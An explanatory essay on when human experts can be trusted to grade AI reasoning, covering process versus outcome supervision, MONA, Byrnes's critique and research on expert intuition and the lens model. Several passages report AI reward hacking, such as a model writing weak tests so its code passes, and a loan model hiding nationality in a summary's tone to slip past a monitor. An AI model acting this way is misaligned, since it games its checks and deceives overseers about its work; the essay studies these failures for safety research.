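# When can human experts be trusted to grade AI reasoning?

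## What does it mean to grade an AI's reasoning rather than its results?

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, in stages. A model first learns to predict text. Later it produces answers that are scored, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Sometimes a program scores an answer by comparing it with a key, and sometimes a person, called a grader, scores it.

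Current models write out their reasoning in steps before they answer, so a grader can judge the steps as well as the answer. Outcome supervision means training or checking an AI by the result it reaches, and process supervision means doing so by the steps or plans that lead there. Process supervision works only if graders can tell a good step from a bad one, so we need to study human judgment as well as AI to learn whether people can do this, and in which fields.

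A small sum shows the difference. In a school of 64 pupils, 16 walk to school. If the same share walks in a town with 200 pupils, how many walk there? Suppose an AI answers like this:

1. The share who walk is 16/64.
2. Strike out the 6 on top and the 6 below, which leaves 1/4.
3. A quarter of 200 is 50.

The final answer, 50, is correct, but step 2 is invalid. Striking out digits works here only by luck. The same move would turn 26/64 into 2/4, when the true value is 13/32. Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks because its final answer is correct, and so encourages the AI to keep striking out digits. A grader who reads the steps would catch the error at step 2.

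*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, defines the two kinds of reward formally. The outcome reward is 1 if a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 if it doesn't. The process reward is a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, with one term for each of the T steps, and each term depends on the question and the reasoning so far. Outcome rewards are easy to collect wherever a verifier exists, but they don't show where a mistake occurred. Process rewards do show this, but they are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit.

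Solutions like the one above, with a right answer but a wrong step, are common enough to have a name. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) call this a "trace error", and they found far more trace errors in models they trained directly on final answers.

Step 2 also shows that "wrong step" needs a definition, because its conclusion is true (16/64 does equal 1/4) but its justification is invalid. *LeanPRM* (2026), which labels proof steps with the help of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a test set for spotting errors in reasoning, counts a missing justification as an error only when it damages the solution. *LeanPRM* suggests, without testing it directly, that this difference explains most of the gap between its verifier's verdicts and the ProcessBench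 labels.

### How grades become training

Nobody can read everything a model writes during training, so developers ask graders to label a sample and then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the labels.

Uesato and colleagues used human grades of reasoning steps to train an AI on grade-school word problems. Graders saw a problem, a reference solution and the AI's attempt, and marked the first step that contained a major mistake. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which yielded 9,856 step labels on 1,560 attempts. From these labels the reward model learned to estimate, after each step, the probability that everything so far was right. The AI then proposed 96 candidates for each next step, and the procedure kept the one the reward model scored highest, until the AI reached an answer. The AI trained on these finished solutions so that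 it would produce such steps unaided, and the cycle started again. The graders took no part in this stage, but the reward model applied their judgments to many steps they had never seen. If the graders share a mistaken idea of what a good step looks like, this process spreads that idea too.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more labels, about 800,000, on harder mathematics. They used their reward model to pick the best of many finished solutions, but did not take the next step of training the AI on the reward model's scores.

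Labels on that scale cost a lot, so developers have looked for alternatives to human graders. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) sorts the sources of step labels into human, automated and mixed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common automated method, in which a model finishes a solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of endings that match the known answer. In the school sum, this method gives a high mark to striking out the sixes, because nearly every ending will reach 50 once the share stands at 1/4. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) warns that such estimates can drift from the correctness of the step itself. The method still judges steps by outcomes, so it needs a known answer. Lean needs a claim that someone can state formally,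 and much of the reasoning that people would like from an AI has neither.

### Tasks without outcomes

Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote about those tasks in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), an essay for Ought, the organisation then building the AI research assistant Elicit. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers optimise the whole system to produce good final results. At the other, people break the task into pieces they understand and supervise each piece directly.

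The essay's argument for grading process starts from what data exist. Outcome data are plentiful for short tasks, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading someone in a brief conversation. For long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research, such as predicting the long-term consequences of vaccines, collecting outcomes is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". The essay argues that a developer who can train only on outcomes will end up with AI that is good at persuasion and poor at the thinking a society needs to handle AI well. If people can instead split a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, they can demonstrate and grade the short ones today. The essay's worked example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The steps are to clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each study is a randomised trial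 and whether its population resembles the reader, discard the studies that fail, and summarise the rest.

Another argument for grading reasoning is safety. Any measurable outcome is a stand-in for what people want, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the job. Grading the reasoning removes or at least weakens that incentive. The authors concede that optimising a whole system for one measure will nearly always improve that measure, so they expect steady pressure away from process supervision.

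How convincing this is depends a good deal on the task. Each question in the iron review has an answer that a careful reader can find in the paper. But in the essay's business adviser example, the outcome-supervised version learns from business returns, while the process-supervised version imitates decisions that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known, with AI tools to help the supervisor think. The supervisor can't use a table of study designs to settle whether a product launch looks good, and has to know something about launches.

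### Byrnes's doubts

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes first objects to the case for the idea as he had understood it from Ought's essay. An AI working out how to make cheaper lidar (laser ranging) for cars might think for a while, print "Step 1 is to list the different technical approaches", think again, and print the next step. The printed steps look like a process that humans can follow, but each one is the outcome of thinking that nobody can see. Byrnes describes the idea that the printed steps are all that is going on as a hope rather than a plan.

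The rest of his critique addresses a version he attributes to Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, and he notes that Ought's may differ. In Karnofsky's version, an auditor sometimes pauses the AI before it carries out a proposed step, judges how sensible the step looks, and uses that judgment to train only the thinking since the previous step. Byrnes grants that this solves one real problem. An AI that gained a little money or influence unnoticed, and did better at its task as a result, would get no reward for it, because the training signal doesn't depend on consequences. He still thinks the AI could develop long-term aims of its own. He also expects the loss of ability to be enormous once AI systems become very capable, possibly so large that they get nothing significant done.

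In one of his examples for that last claim, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be a superb idea, but to reward it properly, the auditor would have to pick it out from a thousand or a million similar-looking proposals as the one that moves the project forward, and she hasn't worked on the project. In the lidar case, the AI says that it is unsure about laser safety rules and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor cannot see whether the AI is really unsure, so she can only reward requests that seem to her like the sort that would clear up confusion.

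Byrnes's views concern a future AI whose learning algorithms loosely resemble those of the human brain, and he says they may not apply to language models. This caveat somewhat weakens his worry about hidden aims, but it weakens the bolt supplier example much less. An auditor can lack the context to judge a proposal whatever architecture produced it, and an audit that supplies the missing context may come close to redoing the project.

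### MONA

Researchers at Google DeepMind later turned the same idea into a training method and tested it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, spell the name out as "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows rewards, the AI learns to choose the action that maximises the reward now plus all the rewards it can expect later. That sum teaches it to plan, including plans that no human would understand. MONA cuts the sum down to a single step:

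*reward for a step = immediate reward + approval*

The approval is an estimate of how much the step has improved the chance that the whole task succeeds, made by an overseer who may be a human grader or a program standing in for one. All the foresight in training therefore comes from the overseer. *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, 2025) strictly requires that the approval not depend on what happens after the action. The overseer may hear the AI's explanation, run a prediction market or spend thousands of hours on research, as long as nobody looks at the result.

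One experiment shows why anyone would accept such a restriction. A language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. An evaluator scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write weak tests and code that passed them, so it got a high measured reward for bad code. Under MONA, with the same scoring, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

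In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision based on its summary. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that encoded nationality in the tone of the summary, which the monitor did not catch. The MONA model did not do this, but the encoding returned when the researchers computed approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and checking the result.

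These experiments cannot show whether human foresight is good enough, because no human expert acted as the overseer. Language models did the grading in the two cases above. In a third, a small grid world, the researchers calculated the approval from a known good strategy. Adding noise to that approval made good behaviour less reliable, though even very noisy foresight could work if they let the AI optimise a few steps ahead. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the calculated approval in the grid world with learned, imperfect classifiers and found a trade-off between safety and capability.

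Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose misbehaviour they think developers can still detect and patch. They accept that it gives up brilliant moves that no overseer would have approved, such as move 37 by the program AlphaGo against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. MONA also doesn't remove the AI's incentive to make a single step look better to the overseer than it is.

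### Checking a step and valuing a step

MONA requires an overseer to value steps, which grading the school sum did not. A grader who rejects the struck-out sixes is checking a step, which means deciding whether it is correct by a test available now, such as arithmetic, logic or a source. A grader who approves the email to the bolt supplier is valuing a step, which means deciding whether it will help reach a good result that nobody has seen yet. The email contains nothing to refute, and it is a good step only if the supplier's answer changes the design.

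Grading schemes tend to mix two judgments: whether a step is correct and whether it helps. In the instructions that Lightman and colleagues gave their graders, a step was "neutral" if it was reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and "positive" if it also made progress towards the solution. The difference mattered early in the project, when solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were sensible but made almost no progress. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that judging whether a step helps, as well as whether it is correct, adds to the graders' work. It instead trains a model to estimate the value of a partial solution using final answers, which are plentiful in mathematics.

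Graders may also disagree more when they judge a step's value. *PRO-Step* (2026) studied AI systems that search for documents and then answer questions. One AI model graded the steps, and a stronger one regraded a sample under the same rules. Their agreement, measured by κ (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.82 on answer steps but 0.12 on reasoning steps, where the rules asked whether the step contributed new and useful information. Both graders were machines and the study covers one narrow task, so this is weak evidence about how human experts would do.

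Human experts routinely judge individual steps. A mathematics teacher feels that the second line of a proof is promising because she has followed thousands of proofs to the end. MONA's rule lets graders use that kind of experience, since it excludes only the results of the AI's own actions. But for a vaccine policy that will take thirty years to show its effects, few people have followed even one comparable plan from start to finish, so it is unclear where a grader's sense of a promising step would come from.

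## When does expert intuition become reliable?

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that an expert's own feeling of certainty is a poor guide to whether her intuition can be trusted, and that it is better to look at the environment she works in and her chances to learn from it. Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman were leading figures from opposing camps in a long-running debate among psychologists. Klein's camp studied professionals whose quick judgments were remarkably good, while Kahneman's studied professionals with just as much training and confidence whose judgments were close to worthless. The two spent several years trying to settle the matter, and report that they had expected to disagree about a lot but mostly agreed.

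### Firefighters, nurses and officer candidates

Klein belongs to a school called naturalistic decision making, whose members study experienced people at work. In the 1980s he and two colleagues investigated how fire commanders choose a plan when they have no time to compare several. Commanders usually thought of only one plan, though the researchers had expected them to weigh two. A commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plan that suited it and imagined carrying it out. If the plan worked in his imagination, he gave the order. If it had a flaw, he tried to repair it, and he turned to another plan only if he couldn't. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making.

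Other researchers in the same school studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. The researchers went through particular cases with them in detail and identified a set of cues, some of which were not yet in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then became a training programme for new staff.

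In *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, a review of Klein's best-known book, Collins counts the reliance on field observation instead of experiments as the main weakness of Klein's approach. Klein answers that many other sciences also rely on observation. Still, the fire studies are better evidence of how commanders decide than of how often they decide well.

Kahneman's school, heuristics and biases, goes back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting things like academic success or violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but they were more accurate in almost every study. In a 2000 review of 136 comparisons, the formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

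Kahneman read Meehl in 1955, while he was a psychologist in the Israeli army. One of his duties was to assess candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. He strongly felt that he got to know each candidate, and he was convinced that he could predict how the man would do in training and later in combat. Statistics from the officer school later showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he remained convinced. Kahneman named this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

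### Intuition as recognition

Both men accept an explanation of intuition by Herbert Simon, a psychologist and economist who had studied chess masters. Simon argued that a cue in the situation leads the expert to something stored in memory, which provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote. Simon and his colleague William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. On this view, a master sees a good move in much the same way as anyone sees that a friend is tired, usually without knowing how.

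Intuition is therefore reliable only under two conditions. First, the cue must correlate with what it is supposed to signal. If babies with a certain skin colour fell ill no more often than other babies, remembering a thousand babies would not help a nurse predict illness from skin colour. Second, the expert must have met the cue many times and found out what came next, because otherwise she would not have learned the link between the cue and the outcome.

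Kahneman and Klein's first condition for reliable intuition is a high-validity environment, one where identifiable cues have stable relations to later events or to the outcomes of possible actions. The expert doesn't need to be able to name the cues, just as a child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to say how. The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn, which means prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Both conditions are necessary. Where both hold, Kahneman and Klein expect people with enough talent to become skilled eventually.

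Either condition, the existence of reliable cues or the chance to learn them, can fail without the other. Publicly available cues to how a stock will perform probably don't exist, since the price would already reflect them, so a trader can practise for decades without learning to pick stocks. A fire in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding presumably gives off warning signs, but firefighters who have never met one have had no chance to learn them. Experience can also mislead, in environments that the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls wicked.

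Differences in cues and feedback largely explain why the two research traditions saw such different experts. A burning building gives signs of what it will do next, and the commander finds out within minutes whether he read them correctly. The interview that Kahneman used had little to do with later performance, and feedback on performance came as statistics from a distant school. People do worse than formulas where cues are weak, partly because a formula applies a weak cue the same way every time and a person doesn't. Kahneman and Klein therefore don't read Meehl's results as proof that people are stupid. People also do worse where cues are very reliable, because their attention lapses, which is why airports have automatic trains. Arithmetic steps in an AI's reasoning are close to this second case, and a program can check them.

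The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a much more favorable view of quick judgment than Kahneman does. But according to *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, he too holds that expert intuitions are specific to one domain and depend on extensive training with feedback.

Fernand Gobet, who studies expertise, argues that Simon's account has empirical weaknesses, and proposes a theory in which experts store larger structures, called templates. The theory predicts that experts grasp a situation as a whole. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) tested this by briefly showing positions to 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world, and asking them to evaluate each one. Skill explained 44% of the variance in the players' errors, although everyone did worse on complex positions. Chess is about as favourable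 to intuition as any activity, so the result is weak evidence about intuition in strategy or policy. If Gobet is right, graders may find it harder to write down what they are responding to, but they would still have to acquire their templates, which in chess takes thousands of games.

### Validity is not certainty

It would be easy to read "high validity" as "predictable", and to conclude that no one can have good intuitions about risky decisions. Kahneman and Klein rule this out with the example of poker. Suppose a player must pay 20 to stay in a hand, and that she has a one in four chance of gaining 100. On average she gains

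0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 20 = 10

so she should pay, even though she will lose the money three times out of four. The cards she can see tell her something reliable about her chances, and that is all that validity requires. The best moves raise the chance of success without guaranteeing it.

Poker meets the second condition imperfectly. The result of a hand arrives quickly but is ambiguous, because a good decision usually loses. With the numbers above, the player would need about a hundred such hands before her average winnings were clearly distinguishable from luck (two standard errors above zero). A keen player can play that many in an evening or two. An executive who approves product launches may not see a hundred in her whole career, and each will be a different bet.

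Weather forecasters also judge uncertainty very well. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015), a review of the field, cites a study in which it rained on 90% of the days when forecasters had said there was a 90% chance of rain. In many other kinds of prediction, people who are 90% confident are right only about 70% of the time. Forecasters make a judgment every day and learn within 24 hours whether it rained.

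Much work is less predictable than the weather but more predictable than the stock market. In McKinsey's *Strategic decisions*, an interview with Kahneman and Klein, Klein said that most corporate decisions would fail the test of high validity but were still far above the situations that worry the two of them, so a manager's intuition is useful evidence. Kahneman replied that he would be more wary, and he has written on the website Edge that Klein is somewhat biased in favour of raw intuition. Their paper settles what makes an environment good for learning, but it leaves open how far to trust people who learned in a mediocre one, as graders of business plans probably did.

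### The professions that develop skill

James Shanteau, a psychologist who had studied expert judges of many kinds, had looked for such a pattern across professions years earlier. He reviewed studies of expert performance and sorted the professions by the result. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists:

| What Shanteau found | Professions |
|---|---|
| Real skill | livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
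| Poor performance | stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Skill in some tasks, poor performance in others | nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argues that competence depends on five things. Four concern the person: knowledge of the field, certain psychological traits, the cognitive skill to make hard decisions, and good decision strategies. The fifth is a task with suitable characteristics, which he thought researchers had neglected. He used this fifth factor to explain why their findings conflicted. Researchers who found flawed experts had mostly studied fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while those who found impressive experts had mostly studied what he called static fields, such as physics.

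Shanteau, like the later paper, counted predictable outcomes, plenty of experience and good feedback among the favourable task characteristics. He added that it helps if the task repeats, if the expert can break the problem into parts, and if the thing being judged doesn't change. A sample of grain stays the same during an inspection, but a patient changes between sessions, possibly because of something the therapist said. *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains* (Thomas and Lawrence, 2018) still used task characteristics to explain why professions differ so much in skill.

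Mathematicians are on the 1992 list of experts who perform well, but this is limited evidence that they can reliably grade an AI's proofs. The list doesn't include which mathematical tasks the studies covered, and the studies are unlikely to have tested reading proofs written by a machine.

Shanteau's word "static" describes the thing the expert looks at. Stationarity means that the relation between cues and outcomes doesn't change over time. Kahneman and Klein make this stability part of validity, and they require something similar of formulas, which can become obsolete when conditions change. A task can be static without being stationary. For example, a written proof doesn't change, but the relation between how a proof looks and whether it is correct may change when a different AI starts writing the proofs.

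Even an improvement in the AI can cause such a shift. Suppose a certain vague phrase appears in 90% of wrong steps and 10% of right ones. When half of all steps are wrong, a step containing the phrase has a 90% chance of being wrong. If the AI improves until only 20% of steps are wrong, that chance falls to 69%, and when 5% are wrong, it falls to 32%. This happens even though the phrase still appears in the same shares of wrong and right steps. If a grader who learned on the old model keeps rejecting steps because they contain the phrase, most of the steps she rejects will then be right.

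In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, specialists and novices looked for blast cells, immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. Half of the cells were blasts in some blocks of the experiment, and a fifth were in others. The specialists distinguished blasts from other cells better than the novices did. When blasts became rarer, both groups shifted their threshold for calling a cell a blast, but the specialists shifted theirs less. Experience seems to have reduced the effect of the changing rate without removing it.

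### Skill in one task and none in the next

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists, one of experts who perform well and one of experts who perform poorly. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as the money that customers owe a firm, and much worse with soft data such as signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for having real skill in some tasks of a profession and none in others, and they think it is usual. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain well but are worse at predicting hail.

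A person can be an expert in one part of a job and not in another. Larrick and Feiler describe a financial analyst who studies a company's shares. A fairly simple rule, based on the price-to-earnings ratio in the market, gives a good estimate of what the shares are worth today, and analysts tend to agree on it. But changes in the price are close to random, so the analyst is an expert in estimating the current value and not in predicting how the price will change.

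A mathematician who grades an AI may be good at checking whether a step is correct but not at judging how valuable it is, and success at checking is not evidence of skill at judging value. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010) conclude in *Expertise of Court Judges* that researchers should assess experts on the specific tasks of their field, not on general characteristics.

Judging is also a different task from doing. Competitions often choose judges for their skill as performers, but *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers* (Larson and Billeter, 2017) presents evidence that this skill can make them less accurate at judging beginners. A skilled researcher could have similar trouble grading an AI whose work is far from what she is used to, though no one has shown that the finding applies to grading AI.

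Kahneman and Klein say that experts usually can't feel where their skill stops, because a correct intuition feels the same as a baseless one. Confidence depends largely on whether the information is consistent, whatever its quality, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat the same thing produce more confidence than they deserve. Fluent AI reasoning, in which each step agrees with the last, is this kind of evidence.

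Kahneman blames fractionated expertise for part of the illusion of validity. A psychotherapist or an intelligence analyst gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, much of it encouraging, and the resulting confidence spreads to long-term judgments, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. The experts Klein studies seem less prone to this. Structural engineers and weather forecasters typically won't give opinions outside their area, and Klein suspects that clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes have taught them the limits of their expertise. If both observations are right, experts are most likely to know their limits in fields where their judgment is already good.

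### Inferring validity from failure

The argument so far risks being circular. Kahneman and Klein say that experts fail to develop skill where validity is low, but much of their evidence that long-term political forecasting has low validity is that the experts Philip Tetlock studied did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Collins, in *Expertise*, a set of teaching notes, likewise treats the lack of evidence for skilled stock pickers as a sign that the stock market has low validity. If failure shows that validity is low, and low validity explains failure, no result could prove the theory wrong, and no one can use it to decide in advance which graders to trust.

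We often have reasons to expect low validity that don't depend on how experts perform. The argument about stock prices, which Collins also gives, is about how markets absorb information, and it would hold even if nobody had ever tested a stockbroker. A better approach is to measure validity without the experts. Larrick and Feiler describe a quantity called Re, which measures how well all the available cues together predict an outcome. A statistician can estimate it from records of cues and outcomes. Re is zero for a fair coin, and no judge can consistently predict its flips better than chance.

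Expert failure doesn't prove that there was nothing to learn. Baseball scouts had watched players for decades, with ample opportunity to learn, yet they gave too much weight to things like a player's appearance. Anyone who judged by their record would have concluded that talent is unpredictable. Statisticians then showed that useful cues had been there all along, and that teams had overvalued speed and undervalued patience and power at the plate.

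Measuring validity also has limits, because a statistician can only use cues that someone has written down. Before the research on neonatal nurses, a formula based on the published signs of infection would have made the babies' illness look less predictable than it was. An estimate of Re is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum. It also requires a good number of recorded outcomes. Fields like long-range policy, where an independent measure of validity is most needed, have few of them, so people there may have to rely on the inference from failure.

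Some indirect evidence supports these conditions. *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (Macnamara et al., 2014) pooled studies of how much structured practice explains differences in performance. Practice explained 26% of the variance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. We would expect roughly this pattern if practice helps most where rules are fixed and results come quickly. The comparison is imperfect, because professions also differ from games in how well performance can be measured, and critics object that the analysis broadened the original meaning of deliberate practice.

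### Who counts as an expert?

The two schools also define experts differently. Klein's school usually identifies them by asking their colleagues. A fire captain counts as an expert if others say that a fire would have spread less had he been there. Kahneman's school prefers to compare a professional's accuracy with that of the best formula using the same information. This test is much harder, and a clinician who is better than a novice but worse than the formula can pass the first test and fail the second. The schools may have disagreed only because they held experts to different standards.

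Experts can be compared with one another or with a formula, and neither scale is wrong. A hospital choosing between two clinicians wants to know which is better, while a developer choosing between human graders and an automatic check needs the comparison with the formula. But colleagues' opinions of an expert are only as good as the evidence behind them. Firefighters have seen the burnt buildings, so their opinions of one another have some basis. Larrick and Feiler point out that an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently, and presumably earn the respect of other astrologers, without predicting anything. When Burgman and McBride asked experts to predict how they and their peers would do on sets of questions, the experts largely agreed about who was good, but their rankings were a poor guide to actual scores.

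In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interview senior professionals, turn their reasoning into written standards, have other experts apply these to AI answers, and then build automatic judges that reproduce the experts' labels. All five authors are affiliated with Forum AI, whose method they are presenting. They cite Kahneman and Klein, and suggest that important tasks in intelligence analysis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment arguably meet the conditions for reliable intuition. Shanteau, whom they also cite, listed intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues may be thinking of different tasks within those professions, in which case they would need to say which ones.

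In a test of the method on AI news reporting, two experts who judged the quality of sources reached 0.83 and 0.69 on Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement with the same scale as κ. On neutrality they reached 0.72. That is respectable agreement, but it doesn't show that the grades are right, because experts who learned the same wrong lesson will also agree with each other. There may be no fact to check a neutrality grade against. A grade for a medical or financial plan can be checked against the plan's outcome, and high agreement between graders is only weak evidence of what that outcome would be.

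### Graders who take their time

Graders could object that none of this applies to them. Kahneman and Klein wrote about judgments that come to mind automatically, whereas a person grading an AI's reasoning may have an hour, a calculator and a library.

The objection is largely right about checking a step. Kahneman and Klein use a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. Nobody needs ten years of feedback to do this sum, but people who can check an answer don't always do so. About half of the students at the most selective American universities got the puzzle wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones.

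Slow thinking is less able to correct a grader's judgment of a step's value, because it needs knowledge to work from. The fire commanders deliberated when they imagined carrying out a plan, but they could do this only because they knew how flames move through a building. Mistakes in fast thinking can also carry over into slow thinking. Suppose researchers ask some people whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 and others whether it costs more or less than $30,000, then ask everyone to estimate the average price. Based on earlier research on this effect, called anchoring, Kahneman and Klein expect the two groups' estimates to differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the two figures. People work out their estimates deliberately, but the first figure has already influenced which cars come to mind, and they confidently deny that it affected them. An AI's forecast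 of a plan's benefits can influence a grader in the same way if she reads it before making her own.

Deliberation loosens the second condition, because a person who reasons explicitly can use what other people have learned from feedback. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning. A medical student doesn't have to discover by trial and error which treatments work, because she can look up the studies before she meets a patient. Similarly, a grader with no experience of iron supplements can use the trials to judge an AI's advice about them. Deliberation doesn't loosen the first condition. If no observable cue is associated with the outcome, thinking longer doesn't make a judgment more reliable.

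Making experts more deliberate does not always improve their judgment. In a study that Larrick and Feiler describe, doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of the features in the photograph, or from the list followed by the photograph. Residents, the novices in the study, did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list than when they looked at the photograph in their usual way. Every feature on the list was accurate, but only some were relevant, and the experienced doctors had already learned which ones to ignore. The rubrics that developers give graders resemble those lists. They may well help graders who are still unskilled and hinder skilled ones, so a developer has to know how skilled her graders are before she can tell whether a rubric helps.

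## How do judges learn which cues to trust, and how much feedback does it take?

The experienced doctors in the skin disease study had learned which features to ignore. To measure that kind of learning, psychologists have to separate how well a person uses the available cues from how accurate anyone could be using those cues. Many use Egon Brunswik's lens model. In this model, a judge can't see the outcome she wants to know, such as whether a research plan will work. She sees only cues, and each cue has one relation to the outcome and another to her judgment. The more closely these relations match, the more accurate she is.

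### An equation for accuracy

Suppose a grader scores 300 research plans, and somebody later records how well each one turned out. Somebody also notes the cues in each plan, such as whether it begins with a pilot study and how many of its steps depend on one another. A statistician can then fit two formulas, each a weighted sum of the same cues. One formula predicts the outcome and the other predicts the grader's score. The lens model equation, in the form that L. R. Tucker gave it in 1964, connects them:

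*r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)*

Here r is the grader's accuracy, the correlation between her scores and the outcomes. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The other four terms are also correlations. The table defines them and gives invented values for two kinds of grading.

| Term | What it measures | Algebra steps | Research plans |
|---|---|---|---|
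| Re, predictability | how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| G, matching | how closely the predictions from the grader's weights follow those from the best weights | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Rs, consistency | how closely the grader's scores follow her own formula | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C, skill outside the formulas | whether the part of her scores that her formula misses goes with the part of the outcomes that the other formula misses | 0 | 0 |
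| r, accuracy | how closely her scores follow the outcomes | 0.77 | 0.20 |

When C is zero, the second half of the equation is also zero, so accuracy is the product of the three remaining factors. That gives 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.77 for algebra steps and 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.20 for research plans. If scores and outcomes both follow bell curves, a grader with an accuracy of 0.77 who compares two items will prefer the better one about 78% of the time. A grader with an accuracy of 0.20 will prefer it about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

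The second grader weights the cues somewhat wrongly, and she is inconsistent, so she might give the same plan 8 on Monday and 5 on Friday. If training cured both faults completely, her accuracy would rise to 1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and she would pick the better of two plans 63% of the time. No weighted sum of those cues can be more accurate than that, because Re, which is 0.4 here, is defined as the accuracy of the best one.

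She could exceed that ceiling only by noticing a cue that isn't on the list, or by combining the cues in a way a weighted sum can't express. C measures both. If her C were 0.3, the second half of the equation would add 0.3 × 0.92 × 0.71 = 0.20 and double her accuracy. The neonatal nurses presumably had a high C before researchers wrote their cues down.

### Five decades of measurements

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 78 papers from 1954 to 2006 that reported these quantities. The papers covered 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments, including forecasts of hail, predictions of violence among new prison inmates and the selection of life insurance salesmen. The published version (2008) covers a slightly different set, 249 tasks from 86 papers, and has the same main conclusions.

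In the 2007 version, accuracy averaged 0.55, matching 0.81, predictability 0.79, consistency 0.80 and C only 0.05. Wrong weights, the limits of the task and people's inconsistency therefore each reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

Matching and consistency were barely correlated with predictability, so people handled noisy tasks about as skilfully as predictable ones. If this also holds for graders, the example of the invented grader of research plans is too pessimistic. With average matching and consistency, she would reach 0.81 × 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.26, which is still poor. But in studies outside the laboratory, judges were more consistent when the task was more predictable (a correlation of 0.52), so her low consistency may be realistic.

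Matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. A written research plan has far more than three cues. In tasks with many cues, people were more accurate when they had to find and read the cues themselves (0.62) than when the experimenter gave them the values (0.46). Those who found the cues themselves weighted them better but were less consistent. This comparison is between different studies, not the same people under two conditions, but it fits the finding that a list of features hindered experienced doctors.

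Only 27 of the tasks involved experts. The experts' accuracy averaged 0.49 and the novices' 0.56, a difference that could easily be chance, and the experts' tasks were somewhat less predictable. After adjusting for predictability, Karelaia and Hogarth found that the experts were more consistent than the novices but no better at weighting the cues. The experts' C was 0.17, against 0.03 for novices, so the formulas probably did not capture some of the experts' skill.

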